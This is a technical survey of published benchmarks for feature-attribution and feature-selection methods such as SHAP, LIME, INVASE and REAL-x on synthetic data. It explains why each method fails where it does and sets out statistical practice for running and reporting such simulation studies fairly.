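Correlation can also weaken rankings from tree-based models. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just Add Noise*, generated 200 observations of 25 continuous and 25 binary features, with five of each kind important. In the correlated version, each continuous feature was centred at 1 or −1 depending on its binary partner, for a correlation of 0.71. They measured the ranking by the probability that a random important feature scores above a random null one. The values below are for a linear relationship with the response:

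| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Random forest with small noise added to binary features | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost with the same noise | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A random forest can split a continuous feature at many points but a binary feature at only one, so its scores favour continuous features. Adding noise to the binary features largely removes this bias, and the remaining fall from 0.94 to 0.86 is better evidence of the effect of correlation. But the continuous features also have a higher variance in the correlated version (2, compared with 1 in the independent version), which makes their effects in the linear model stronger relative to those of the binary features.

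Li and Melikechi used the scores to select features at different target FDRs. For most targets, the ordinary random forest selected all 25 continuous features and no binary ones, so its FDR was 0.8 and its TPR 0.5, with or without correlation. The FDR of XGBoost without added noise tended to exceed the target, especially when features were correlated.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, use the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to separate a feature's own effect from that of its neighbours. For normal inputs, their method estimates

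$$\mathbb E\big[y\,(\Sigma^{-1}xx^\top\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma^{-1})\big]$$

and selects features from its leading eigenvectors. If $y=x_1^2$, the only non-zero entry of this matrix belongs to $x_1$, whatever its correlation with $x_2$. By contrast, a simple comparison of squared features with the label gives $x_1$ a covariance of 2 and $x_2$ a covariance of $2\rho^2$, or 1.62 at $\rho=0.9$.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. Each diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is one divided by a feature's variance given the others. For 11 equally correlated features at $\rho=0.9$, each entry is about 9, so the random error in the corresponding entry of the estimate grows roughly ninefold. Du and colleagues report the true and false positive rates rather than the FDR, although only 5 of the 200 or more features in their simulations were relevant.

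## What published comparisons have found about each method

Ellinson and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on independent inputs, testing eight methods on each of the six Syn datasets. They trained on 10,000 samples, tested on another 10,000 and repeated each experiment 20 times. Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-x learn from the labels and choose how many features to select for each input. L2X, SHAP and LIME need a list length $k$, which the researchers set to 2 for Syn1, 4 for Syn2 and Syn3, and 5 for the other three. They applied SHAP to a tuned XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, and LIME to a separate baseline model. The last two methods, a random forest and the lasso, each give one list of features for all inputs.

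Each cell gives the median TPR and FDR as percentages. The bottom row, calculated from the base rates, shows the average result of selecting $k$ features at random:

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100/0 | 100/0 | 99/0 | 99/4 | 97/3 | 98/4 |
| INVASE | 100/0 | 100/0 | 91/0 | 90/4 | 83/1 | 90/9 |
| REAL-x | 100/9 | 100/4 | 82/1 | 98/15 | 88/9 | 91/4 |
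| SHAP | 64/36 | 95/5 | 92/8 | 72/38 | 74/38 | 72/28 |
| LIME | 19/81 | 100/0 | 96/4 | 54/51 | 50/54 | 51/49 |
| L2X | 30/70 | 75/25 | 43/57 | 44/65 | 53/57 | 53/47 |
| Random forest | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 67/40 | 67/40 | 60/40 |
| Lasso | 0/100 | 50/50 | 75/25 | 58/55 | 56/50 | 60/40 |
| Random selection | 18/82 | 36/64 | 36/64 | 45/64 | 45/64 | 45/55 |

LIME on Syn1 and L2X on Syn4 did no better than chance. The lasso's 0% on Syn1 is also consistent with chance, because picking two features at random misses both important ones 65% of the time.

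The random forest's results on Syn4 are exactly what a single fixed list of $X_3$ to $X_6$ and $X_{11}$ would give. This list contains all the important features and no others when $X_{11}\ge0$, but only one of the three important features and four null ones when $X_{11}<0$, which averages to a TPR of 67% and an FDR of 40%. SHAP can give each input a different list, but did only slightly better on Syn4. LIME did worse than the fixed list on all three datasets with a switch.

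### Why LIME fails on a product

LIME found all four features in Syn2 but performed at chance on Syn1. Both formulas are non-linear, so non-linearity alone can't explain the difference. The software Ellinson and colleagues used sorts each numeric feature into quartiles by default and records only whether an altered copy falls in the same quartile as the input. The linear model then estimates how much the average output changes when the two quartiles match.

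This works for a sum of squares. $X_3^2$ averages 1.86 when $X_3$ is in its top quartile and 0.71 across the other three. But in Syn1, $X_1X_2$ averages zero in every quartile of $X_1$, because $X_2$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The coefficients of both important features are therefore close to zero, so sampling error largely determines the ranking.

LIME gives more weight to perturbed copies that resemble the input, which should help it detect the features in $x_1x_2$. In a small neighbourhood of the input, $x_1x_2$ changes with $x_1$ at a rate of $x_2$, which a linear model can pick up. A score near chance suggests that the neighbourhood was too wide for this.

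### Why SHAP credits features from the wrong formula

SHAP's rates on Syn4 imply that it found about 94% of the important features when $X_{11}\ge0$ but only about 50% when $X_{11}<0$, where the label depends on the product. Part of the reason is the definition of the Shapley value. Suppose SHAP explains $U$ itself, with unknown features drawn from their true distribution. For an input with $X_{11}<0$, the exact scores include

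$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac{5}{12}x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_i=\tfrac14(x_i^2-1)\ \text{ for } i=3,\dots,6.$$

The null features $X_3$ to $X_6$ get nonzero scores because SHAP reveals each of them before $X_{11}$ in half of the possible orders. While $X_{11}$ is unknown, the sum of squares might still apply, so revealing $x_3$ changes the expected output. If $x_1=x_2=0.5$ and $x_3=2$, the important features $X_1$ and $X_2$ score 0.10 each and the null feature $X_3$ scores 0.75.

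When $X_{11}\ge0$, the important features $X_3$ to $X_6$ get scores of $\tfrac34(x_i^2-1)$ and the null features $X_1$ and $X_2$ get only $\tfrac1{12}x_1x_2$, so errors are much rarer. By a rough calculation, using exact scores would identify about 70% of the important features when $X_{11}<0$. The XGBoost model may account for the rest of the gap, since it has to learn a three-feature interaction.

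Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules for explaining any classifier*, found similar errors in a simpler model with 100 features:

$$Y=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_5\le0,\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_5>0.\end{cases}$$

The inputs were weakly correlated, at about 0.14. SHAP and LIME explained a random forest with an $R^2$ of 99%, and the researchers took the top three features from each method. SHAP had a TPR of 73% and an FDR of 27%, while LIME had a TPR of 50% and an FDR of 49%. With independent inputs, exact SHAP would give each feature in the unused sum a quarter of its value and each feature in the active sum three-quarters.

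Amoukou and Brunel's own method looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction nearly the same with a probability of at least 90%. It had a TPR of 99% and an FDR of 2%. However, it searched only the ten features that the forest used most often, which excluded most of the 95 noise features, while SHAP and LIME ranked all 100 features.

### How INVASE and L2X lose the switch feature

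INVASE and L2X each train a selector network and a predictor network together, and replace the features the selector leaves out with zeros. *INVASE* also describes a third network, a baseline that helps train the selector. INVASE's training penalises each selected feature, which favours selecting fewer features.

If the selector leaves out $X_{11}$ whenever it is positive, the predictor receives exactly zero, a value that a normally distributed variable almost never takes, and can learn that zero means "positive". Predictions stay as accurate with one fewer feature, so training rewards this trick. Ellinson and colleagues proved that it works for any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. The networks can leave out such a feature at least as often as its most likely range occurs, which is half the time for $X_{11}$. INVASE selected $X_{11}$ for about 51% of inputs,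 and L2X selected it for about 58%.

INVASE's true positive rates closely match this explanation. Missing one important feature on half the inputs lowers the TPR from 100% to 90% if those inputs have five important features, and to 83% if they have three. INVASE scored 90%, 83% and 90% on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. When Ellinson and colleagues added $X_{11}$ to INVASE's lists by hand, all three rates rose to at least 99.8%.

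Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already proved that joint training can produce a selector that never selects the switch feature. If the selector picks $X_1$ and $X_2$, the predictor can infer from that choice alone which formula applies. In their experiments on the same three datasets, INVASE selected $X_{11}$ for 38% to 47% of inputs and L2X for 24% to 62%. They attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and to spare places on L2X's list.

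The selector can even encode the prediction in its choice of features. When Jethani and colleagues ran L2X on images of handwritten digits, it selected one pixel per image, and its predictor still identified 96% of the digits, based on the pixel's position. A separate predictor, trained on images with randomly hidden pixels, identified only 11% from the same selections, about the same as guessing.

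#### Three attempts to prevent it

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-x, which trains its predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code from the selector. They compared it with BASE-x, a version that trains the two networks together but is otherwise very similar. On Syn4, REAL-x selected the switch for every input, while BASE-x selected it for 35%. REAL-x had a TPR of 98% and an FDR of 11%, compared with 85% and 1% for BASE-x. The comparison is good evidence that joint training causes BASE-x to miss the switch. Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-x's higher FDR to having to predict from random selections.

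Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces removed features with random draws from the data. A removed $X_{11}$ then looks like any other value, and Hide&Seek's median selection rate for the switch was 100%. Its results also depend on increasing the penalty for selected features slowly at first. Its mean TPR over the six datasets was 98% when the penalty grew quadratically during training, compared with 78% when it grew linearly.

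Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, showed that REAL-x can still leak information through its selections. Using ten binary features, they calculated the highest accuracy possible without such leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE and REAL-x all exceeded that limit. REAL-x can leak because its selector sees the whole input and can reveal whichever features push the predictor towards the right answer.

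SUWR, the paper's own method, selects features in steps and bases each choice only on values it has already revealed. This rules out leakage, but SUWR must make its first choice without seeing any values. On the datasets with a switch, it learned to reveal $X_{11}$ first. On Syn4, it had a TPR of 98% and an FDR of 20%.

Joint training doesn't always cause a method to leave out the switch feature, $X_5$. In Amoukou and Brunel's experiment, INVASE had a TPR of 99%, so it must have selected $X_5$ almost every time. But its FDR was 87%, which corresponds to about 23 selected features per input when only three matter. The penalty was probably too weak to make INVASE drop more features.

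### What a larger training set changes

Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million training samples, running each method once per dataset. The table gives the TPR and FDR for Syn1 and Syn4:

| Method | Syn1, 10,000 | Syn1, 1,000,000 | Syn4, 10,000 | Syn4, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100/0 | 100/0 | 99/4 | 100/1 |
| INVASE | 100/0 | 100/0 | 90/4 | 90/1 |
| REAL-x | 100/9 | 100/0 | 98/15 | 95/4 |
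| SHAP | 64/36 | 98/2 | 72/38 | 70/38 |
| LIME | 19/81 | 24/76 | 54/51 | 55/49 |
| L2X | 30/70 | 100/0 | 44/65 | 83/32 |

SHAP itself needs no training, so its gain on Syn1 came mainly from a better XGBoost model. On Syn4, the extra data made no difference. That result is consistent with SHAP's definition causing many of the errors, but the XGBoost model could also have stopped improving because it had too few or too shallow trees.

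LIME stayed close to chance on Syn1, which supports the explanation that its linear model cannot represent a product. INVASE's TPR on Syn4 to Syn6 was 90%, 84% and 90%, almost the same as with less data. More data could not help it select the switch, because its training objective rewards leaving the switch out.

L2X improved the most when given a million samples instead of 10,000, and its result at 10,000 is weak evidence of how well it could explain a model after proper training. The extra data may not be the only reason, because L2X updates its networks after each small batch. If Ellinson and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data the same, a million samples also gave it a hundred times as many updates. At 10,000 samples, it took only three seconds to train and explain the whole test set.

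Sample size does not explain every change in the larger experiment. REAL-x's TPR on Syn2 fell from 100% to 87%, but the researchers had also reduced its penalty for the larger dataset, and a single run can be unrepresentative. In both experiments, SHAP explained a different model from LIME, so the difference between their results partly reflects the models. Running both methods on the exact formula would remove this problem.

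### Gradient methods on trained networks

Ellinson and colleagues did not include gradient methods in their main comparison. Koenen and Wright tested several in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), using networks with 20 independent features, 10 of them important. They took the top 10 features by absolute score and repeated the experiment 500 times at each of several training-set sizes. They report the F1 score, which equals the TPR here because the number of selected features matches the number of important ones. Random selection would average 0.5.

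The plain gradient separated important from null features almost perfectly when effects were linear, even with little training data. Gradient times input did worse, particularly with non-linear effects. For example, suppose an important feature has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 0.05, while a null feature has a leftover coefficient of 0.03 and a value of 2. The gradients, 1 and 0.03, rank the features correctly, but multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.05 and 0.06, which ranks the null feature higher.

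DeepSHAP overtook the gradient when effects were non-linear and training data was plentiful. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over many reference inputs, which avoids the near-zero scores that single-reference methods give an important feature whenever its value is close to the reference. The gradient can also miss important features when effects are non-linear. For example, the derivative of $x^2$ is zero at $x=0$.

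In a separate experiment, Koenen and Wright measured how closely each method's scores followed the true size of a feature's effect across inputs. The plain gradient did badly because, for a linear effect $\beta x$, it is always about $\beta$ and doesn't reflect how the contribution changes with $x$. This near-constant value also makes the gradient good at finding the features that a linear model uses.

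#### The 2026 tabular benchmark

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five methods on three classification tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, modifies gradient times input. It averages the products of pairs of gradient components over the training data and uses the resulting matrix to emphasise directions in which the model often responds. The table gives the share of each method's top $k$ features that were also in the true top $k$, averaged over four runs, where $k$ is 5 for the first two tasks and 6 for the third:

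| Method | Linear | Sparse non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

LIME had the best precision on the linear task, but it still assigned 17% of its total score to noise features, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG. On the interaction task, LIME had the worst precision, only slightly above chance.

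The low values on the other two tasks may be close to the realistic maximum. In the sparse task, the score for the first class is $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$. If the ground truth uses only the predicted class's score, as in the linear task, only two features have non-zero importance. The other three places in the true top five then go to features tied at zero. A method that ranked both important features first and filled the remaining places at random would score only about 0.5.

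The ground truth also favours some methods over others. For both non-linear tasks, Katakam calculated it by multiplying the true score's gradient by the input, the operation AGOP-IxG is based on. Because the networks learned from labels, they also had to learn only the differences between class scores. A network can therefore use $x_4$, which affects the second class's score, to calculate its output for the first. An attribution method that assigns $x_4$ importance for the first class then describes the network correctly but gets a lower score.

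### Where the studies agree and where the ranking changes

The studies use different measures and list lengths, which limits direct comparison:

| Study | Main measures | Important features | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jethani and colleagues | TPR, FDR | 3 or 5 of 11 | Set by the method, or tuned for L2X |
| Amoukou and Brunel | TPR, FDR | 3 of 100 | 3 for SHAP and LIME |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues | TPR, FDR | 2 to 5 of 11 | Varies by method |
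| Koenen and Wright | F1 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| Ellinson and colleagues | TPR, FDR | 2 to 5 of 11 | Set by the method, or 2 to 5 |
| Katakam | Rank correlation, top-$k$ precision, share of score on noise | Up to 6 of 20 | 5 or 6 |

Koenen and Wright's F1 scores convert directly to TPR and FDR, but Katakam's measures do not. The same TPR can also mean different things in different studies, since selecting features at random would find half of the important ones in Koenen and Wright's design and 3% in Amoukou and Brunel's. The main results are single points rather than FDR-power curves, so they don't give each method's power at a common FDR.

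The closest match is Syn4, which three studies ran with 10,000 training samples. These are the TPR and FDR that each reported:

| Method | Jethani and colleagues | Oosterhuis and colleagues | Ellinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 81/1 | 91/10 | 90/4 |
| REAL-x | 98/11 | 100/42 | 98/15 |
| L2X | 79/22 | 79/35 | 44/65 |

All three comparisons found that REAL-x has both a higher TPR and a higher FDR than INVASE. But REAL-x's FDR varied from 11% to 42%, and L2X's performance ranged from finding most of the important features to chance. The data came from the same formula, so most of this variation must come from how the researchers configured and trained the methods.

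Whether INVASE or REAL-x is better depends on the FDR limit. In Ellinson and colleagues' results, only INVASE meets a 10% limit, with a TPR of 90%. Both meet a 20% limit, and REAL-x has the higher TPR, at 98%.

SHAP did better than LIME in all the experiments with a switch or with products of features. LIME scored higher on Katakam's linear task and, with 10,000 samples, on Syn2 and Syn3, whose formulas add separate effects. With a million samples, SHAP reached 100% on both Syn datasets, so LIME's lead there probably came from the model SHAP was explaining.

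The ranking also changes when there are more null features. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 noise features to the Syn datasets and reported F1 scores. On Syn6, INVASE scored 84, SHAP 72 and Hide&Seek 70, although Hide&Seek had been best with 11 features. On Syn1, SHAP fell to 14, and LIME and L2X each scored 2, the level expected by chance. INVASE scored 0 on Syn1 with the penalty from ordinary tuning and 100 with the best penalty, which the researchers could identify only because they knew which features were important.

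The definition of an important feature can reverse the ranking of gradient methods. Koenen and Wright count a feature as important if the formula that generates the data uses it, and the plain gradient does very well under that definition. In the 2020 benchmark by Burns, Thomason and Tansey, a feature's importance in the network depends on its value, which should favour gradient times input instead.

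## Checking that a difference between methods is real and fair

On the network with correlated inputs, Burns and colleagues measured two-sided TPRs of 0.641 for the IRT and 0.605 for the OSFT. Both figures are averages over ten runs, and the paper gives no standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether another ten runs would put the OSFT ahead. This omission is common. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) reviewed 100 articles with simulations from a medical statistics journal and found no mention in 93 of the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of repetitions.

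### Runs, inputs and standard errors

If a method's TPR has a standard deviation of $s$ across $R$ independent runs, the standard error of the average TPR is $s/\sqrt R$. This estimates how much the average would vary if the researcher repeated the benchmark with new random numbers. The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a chosen standard error. With $s=0.06$ and a target of 0.01, the researcher needs $(0.06/0.01)^2=36$ runs. *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers*, a medical simulation study, needed 369 repetitions by this calculation and used 500. In Morris and colleagues' review, only four of the 87 articles that stated their number of repetitions justified it.

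A run here means new data, a newly trained model and a fresh application of every attribution method. More inputs can't replace more runs, because all the inputs in a run share one trained model. If that model happens to rely on a null feature, the feature may appear on many lists at once. For $n$ inputs whose results have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean is

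$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,r\,\sigma^2.$$

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula for repeated trainings that share the same settings, and it applies equally to inputs that share a model. Suppose the false discovery proportion has a standard deviation of 0.2 between inputs, and $r=0.05$. For ten runs of 100 inputs each, the correct standard error is 0.015, but treating all 1,000 inputs as independent gives 0.006. Even with unlimited inputs per run, the correct standard error would only fall to 0.014. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, reports a similar problem. Standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

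Inputs count as independent repetitions if the conclusion concerns one fixed model and the attribution method needs no training. Burk and colleagues distinguish this kind of inference from inference about a learning algorithm, which requires retraining. A benchmark that applies attribution methods to a single network thousands of times can produce precise results for that network, but those results may not hold for another network.

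Power at a fixed FDR has no simple standard error, because it comes from the best point on a curve. The researcher can estimate one by drawing ten runs with replacement from the original ten, recomputing the averaged curve and its power, and repeating this a few thousand times. The estimate is rough with only ten runs. The resampling must use whole runs, just as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

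### Comparing methods on the same runs

Some runs are harder than others, for example because the model trained badly. If all the methods explain the same models on the same inputs, a hard run tends to lower all their results, and much of this variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one method's result from another's. Here are made-up TPRs for two methods at an FDR limit of 0.2:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Standard error |
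|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.640 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.610 | 0.018 |
| A − B | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

A plot with separate error bars would show two overlapping ranges. If the two rows are treated as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.024^2+0.018^2}=0.030$ and a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.09, so B could easily be the better method. The paired differences give an interval of 0.01 to 0.05, which is good evidence that A is better. To get the same precision without pairing, the researcher would need about 100 runs of each method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing pairwise differences with their own standard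 errors for this reason.

Bouthillier and colleagues accept method A as better than method B if the confidence interval for A's share of wins lies above 50% and extends beyond 75%. Eight wins out of ten don't quite meet this standard, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads 5.5% of the time. In their simulations, comparing single runs did much worse, finding a difference between equally good methods about 10% of the time and missing about 75% of the differences that mattered.

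Pairing can fail when the methods come from different software packages. Morris and colleagues advise generating the data once and exporting it to each package. They also warn that some programs reset the random seed internally. A version of LIME that did this would reuse the same random changes in every run, so it would look more consistent across runs than it is. To check, the researcher can print the random-number generator's state before running the program and after each of two runs. If the first run changes the state but the second doesn't, the program resets the seed.

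### What a median hides

Ellinson and colleagues report the median of 20 runs in their main table. A method that found every important feature in 11 runs and none in the other nine would have a median TPR of 100% but a mean of 55%. Someone who trained it once would have about a 45% chance of getting a useless explanation.

Their paper also includes boxplots of all 20 runs, which would reveal such failures, and a separate table of means for Hide&Seek. These means are close to the medians, so reporting medians leaves out little about Hide&Seek's performance. Averaged over the six Syn datasets, its mean TPR is 97.7% and its median TPR is 98.8%, while its mean FDR is 2.5% and its median FDR is 1.8%.

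### How easily a new method can look best

Small standard errors don't help if the researcher chose the comparison after seeing the results. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this with a regression method that they invented for the purpose and expected to have no advantage. In the comparison they had registered in advance, it performed almost identically to the elastic net, the standard method it modifies. They then added a non-linear effect to the data, made most variables irrelevant, dropped the elastic net and reported only the conditions with few cases per variable. After these changes, their method looked better than the remaining competitors.

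In an attribution benchmark, a researcher can change the base rate, the number of null features, the pattern of correlation or the FDR limit until the preferred method scores best, and can usually find a reason for each choice afterwards. A method can also fit its own benchmark too closely without any selective reporting. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) reports that three of four new methods did worse on a different study design than in their original papers, though four methods are too few for a general conclusion.

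Pawel and colleagues recommend writing the plan before running the study and dating every later change. Someone can also shuffle the methods' names until the analysis code is final. Pawel and colleagues advise reviewers to ask for conditions in which the new method should fail. Syn1 would be a good choice for the OSFT because it has too few important features for the test's minimum list length. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is foolproof, since a researcher can write the plan after seeing the results.

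### Advantages built into the 2020 benchmark

A benchmark can favour some methods by design even if the researcher reports everything. Burns and colleagues' tests use the exact $Q$, which also defines the ground truth. The other methods run on default settings but use the best cut-off at every FDR.

These advantages don't cancel out, because the best cut-off determines where a list ends but can't change the order of the features. If a method without $Q$ ranks a null feature above an important one, any cut-off that selects the important feature also selects the null one.

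To measure how much $Q$ contributes, a researcher could run the original benchmark, then give every method the exact $Q$, and finally give every method the same slightly wrong $Q$. The runs should be the same each time. Most of the existing methods can use $Q$ with small changes:

| Method | A way to use $Q$ |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Draw the unknown features from $Q$ |
| LIME | Draw the changed values in its altered copies from $Q$ |
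| DeepLIFT | Use the centre of $Q$ as the reference input |
| Gradient times input | Multiply the gradient by the feature's distance from the centre of $Q$ |
| L2X | Give the selector network the centres as extra inputs |
| Saliency | No direct way |

If the tests no longer lead when every method has the exact $Q$, their lead came from the extra information. If they still lead in that case but not with the wrong $Q$, they are better only for users who know $Q$ almost exactly.

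Running the IRT with the wrong $Q$ also checks whether its realised FDR stays within the target $\alpha$. If $Q$ has a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 in the network with independent inputs, ordinary null values look too extreme. With many redraws and pooled inputs, the realised FDR at $\alpha=0.2$ would rise from about 0.14 to 0.28. The FDR-power curve would stay the same, because the p-values would still rank the features by $|x_i|$, so a researcher who looked only at the curve would miss that the FDR exceeds its target. With correlated inputs, errors in the centres of $Q$ can differ between features, so the ranking can get worse too.

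Estimating $Q$ with the conditional samplers in Burk and colleagues' package is one way to make it realistically imperfect. The data used for the estimate should contain only null values. In the independent benchmark, 30% of the values come from $N(4,1)$, and those values would look ordinary under a $Q$ estimated from all the inputs, so the tests would not detect them.

Burns and colleagues had an imperfect $Q$ in their image experiment. The network that filled in an arbitrary patch of sky produced something unrealistic, and the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The OSFT therefore selected the patch as important for recognising an airship.

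The researcher can also rescore the same results against a second ground truth with almost no extra work, and a method's lead is more convincing if it holds under both. On the threshold model, the second ground truth could be the set of features whose pair adds its weight to the output. This set leaves out the features below the threshold that the original ground truth counts as important but that redrawing can't detect, so the OSFT's TPR with independent inputs should rise from 0.836 to about 0.99.

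### Unequal tuning

A user of INVASE who doesn't know which features are important would normally choose the penalty for selected features that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Ellinson and colleagues found that predictions on the Syn datasets were best at penalties of 0.45 and 0.95, but that INVASE identified the important features better at 0.1. They used 0.1 in their main comparison because the original INVASE paper had used it for the same datasets. INVASE's results in that comparison are therefore better than a new user could expect from ordinary tuning.

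In the experiment with 100 features, INVASE failed on Syn1 after ordinary tuning, which set the penalty to 1.2 when the ideal value was 0.6. On Syn5, using the ideal penalty instead of the tuned one raised the F1 score from 63 to 75.

Ellinson and colleagues also used their knowledge of the answers when choosing a version of SHAP. They tried two and kept the one for tree-based models because it performed better on the synthetic data. INVASE and L2X used different activation functions for different datasets, while Hide&Seek used the same one throughout. This tuning makes the results hard to compare with what users would get, although it did not simply favour the researchers' own method.

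A fairer procedure is to try the same number of settings for every method and choose between them on the same validation data, without using the ground truth. The results with the ideal settings can go in a separate column, as a limit on what better tuning could achieve. Ellinson and colleagues came close to this tuning procedure in their housing experiment, where they tried the same nine penalties for Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-x.

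Tuning also involves chance, so ideally every run repeats it. In one of Bouthillier and colleagues' comparisons, this took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours for tuning once and reusing the settings. If the settings stay fixed, it helps to vary everything else, including the training data and their order. It is common to vary only the network's starting weights, but in their experiments this was never much more precise than two fully independent runs, however many times they repeated it.

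### Control runs

Mistakes in the code can produce a plausible curve, so it is worth running cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses several such controls, including a comparison of two samples from the same model. These controls suit an attribution benchmark with $d$ features:

| Control | Expected result | Possible fault if the result differs |
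|---|---|---|
| Random scores | FDR of $1-\pi$ and TPR of $k/d$ at every $k$ | Errors in the counting code |
| The same score for every feature | As for random scores | Ties stay in column order |
| Score of 1 for important features and 0 for null ones | The highest TPR the sweep allows | Scores and ground truth list the features in different orders |
| All values drawn from $Q$, so that no feature is important | FDR of 1 at every $k$, and non-empty lists from the tests at most a share $\alpha$ of the time | Wrong $Q$, or a test whose assumptions fail |
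| One method run twice with different seeds | Paired difference close to zero | Standard errors that are too small |

For the network with independent inputs, random scores should give an FDR of 0.7, and ideal scores should give a TPR of 0.94 at an FDR limit of 0.2. Small deviations are normal. For example, with 1,000 inputs, the FDR of a random top feature has a standard error of 0.014, so a measured value of 0.68 is within the expected variation.

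The control without important features needs more repetitions than the main benchmark. In this control, every non-empty list contains only false discoveries, so the FDR is the share of non-empty lists. If the tests pool the inputs of each run, ten runs produce only ten lists. Estimating a share of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02 takes 400 lists.

The explained model also needs to be checked. Burns and colleagues' network has near-zero test error on ordinary inputs, but the tests, SHAP and LIME also run it on altered inputs, where its error could be larger. The researcher can check this by replacing one feature at a time and comparing the change in the output with $|\tilde x_i|-|x_i|$, the change given by the formula. If the two differ noticeably, the researcher can train the network on a wider range of inputs or apply the methods to the formula itself.

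### What to report

Morris and colleagues suggest describing a simulation study by its aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities it sets out to estimate), methods and performance measures. For someone else to reproduce an FDR-power curve, the report should state:

- the formulas for the inputs and labels as they appear in the code, which can differ from the paper, as with Syn3, and whether the second number in each normal distribution is a variance or a standard deviation
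- the rule that makes a feature important, and the base rate
- how the researcher built the explained model, and its error on original and altered inputs
- each method's software version, settings and reference data or $Q$, and how the researcher chose them
- whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, how the code breaks ties, and whether the sweep varies a list length or a score threshold
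- the order of averaging, and the rules for empty lists and for inputs without important features
- the number of runs and inputs per run, the random seeds, any failed runs and the standard errors of the paired differences
- where to find the code and the raw scores, which allow others to redraw the curve under a different ground truth
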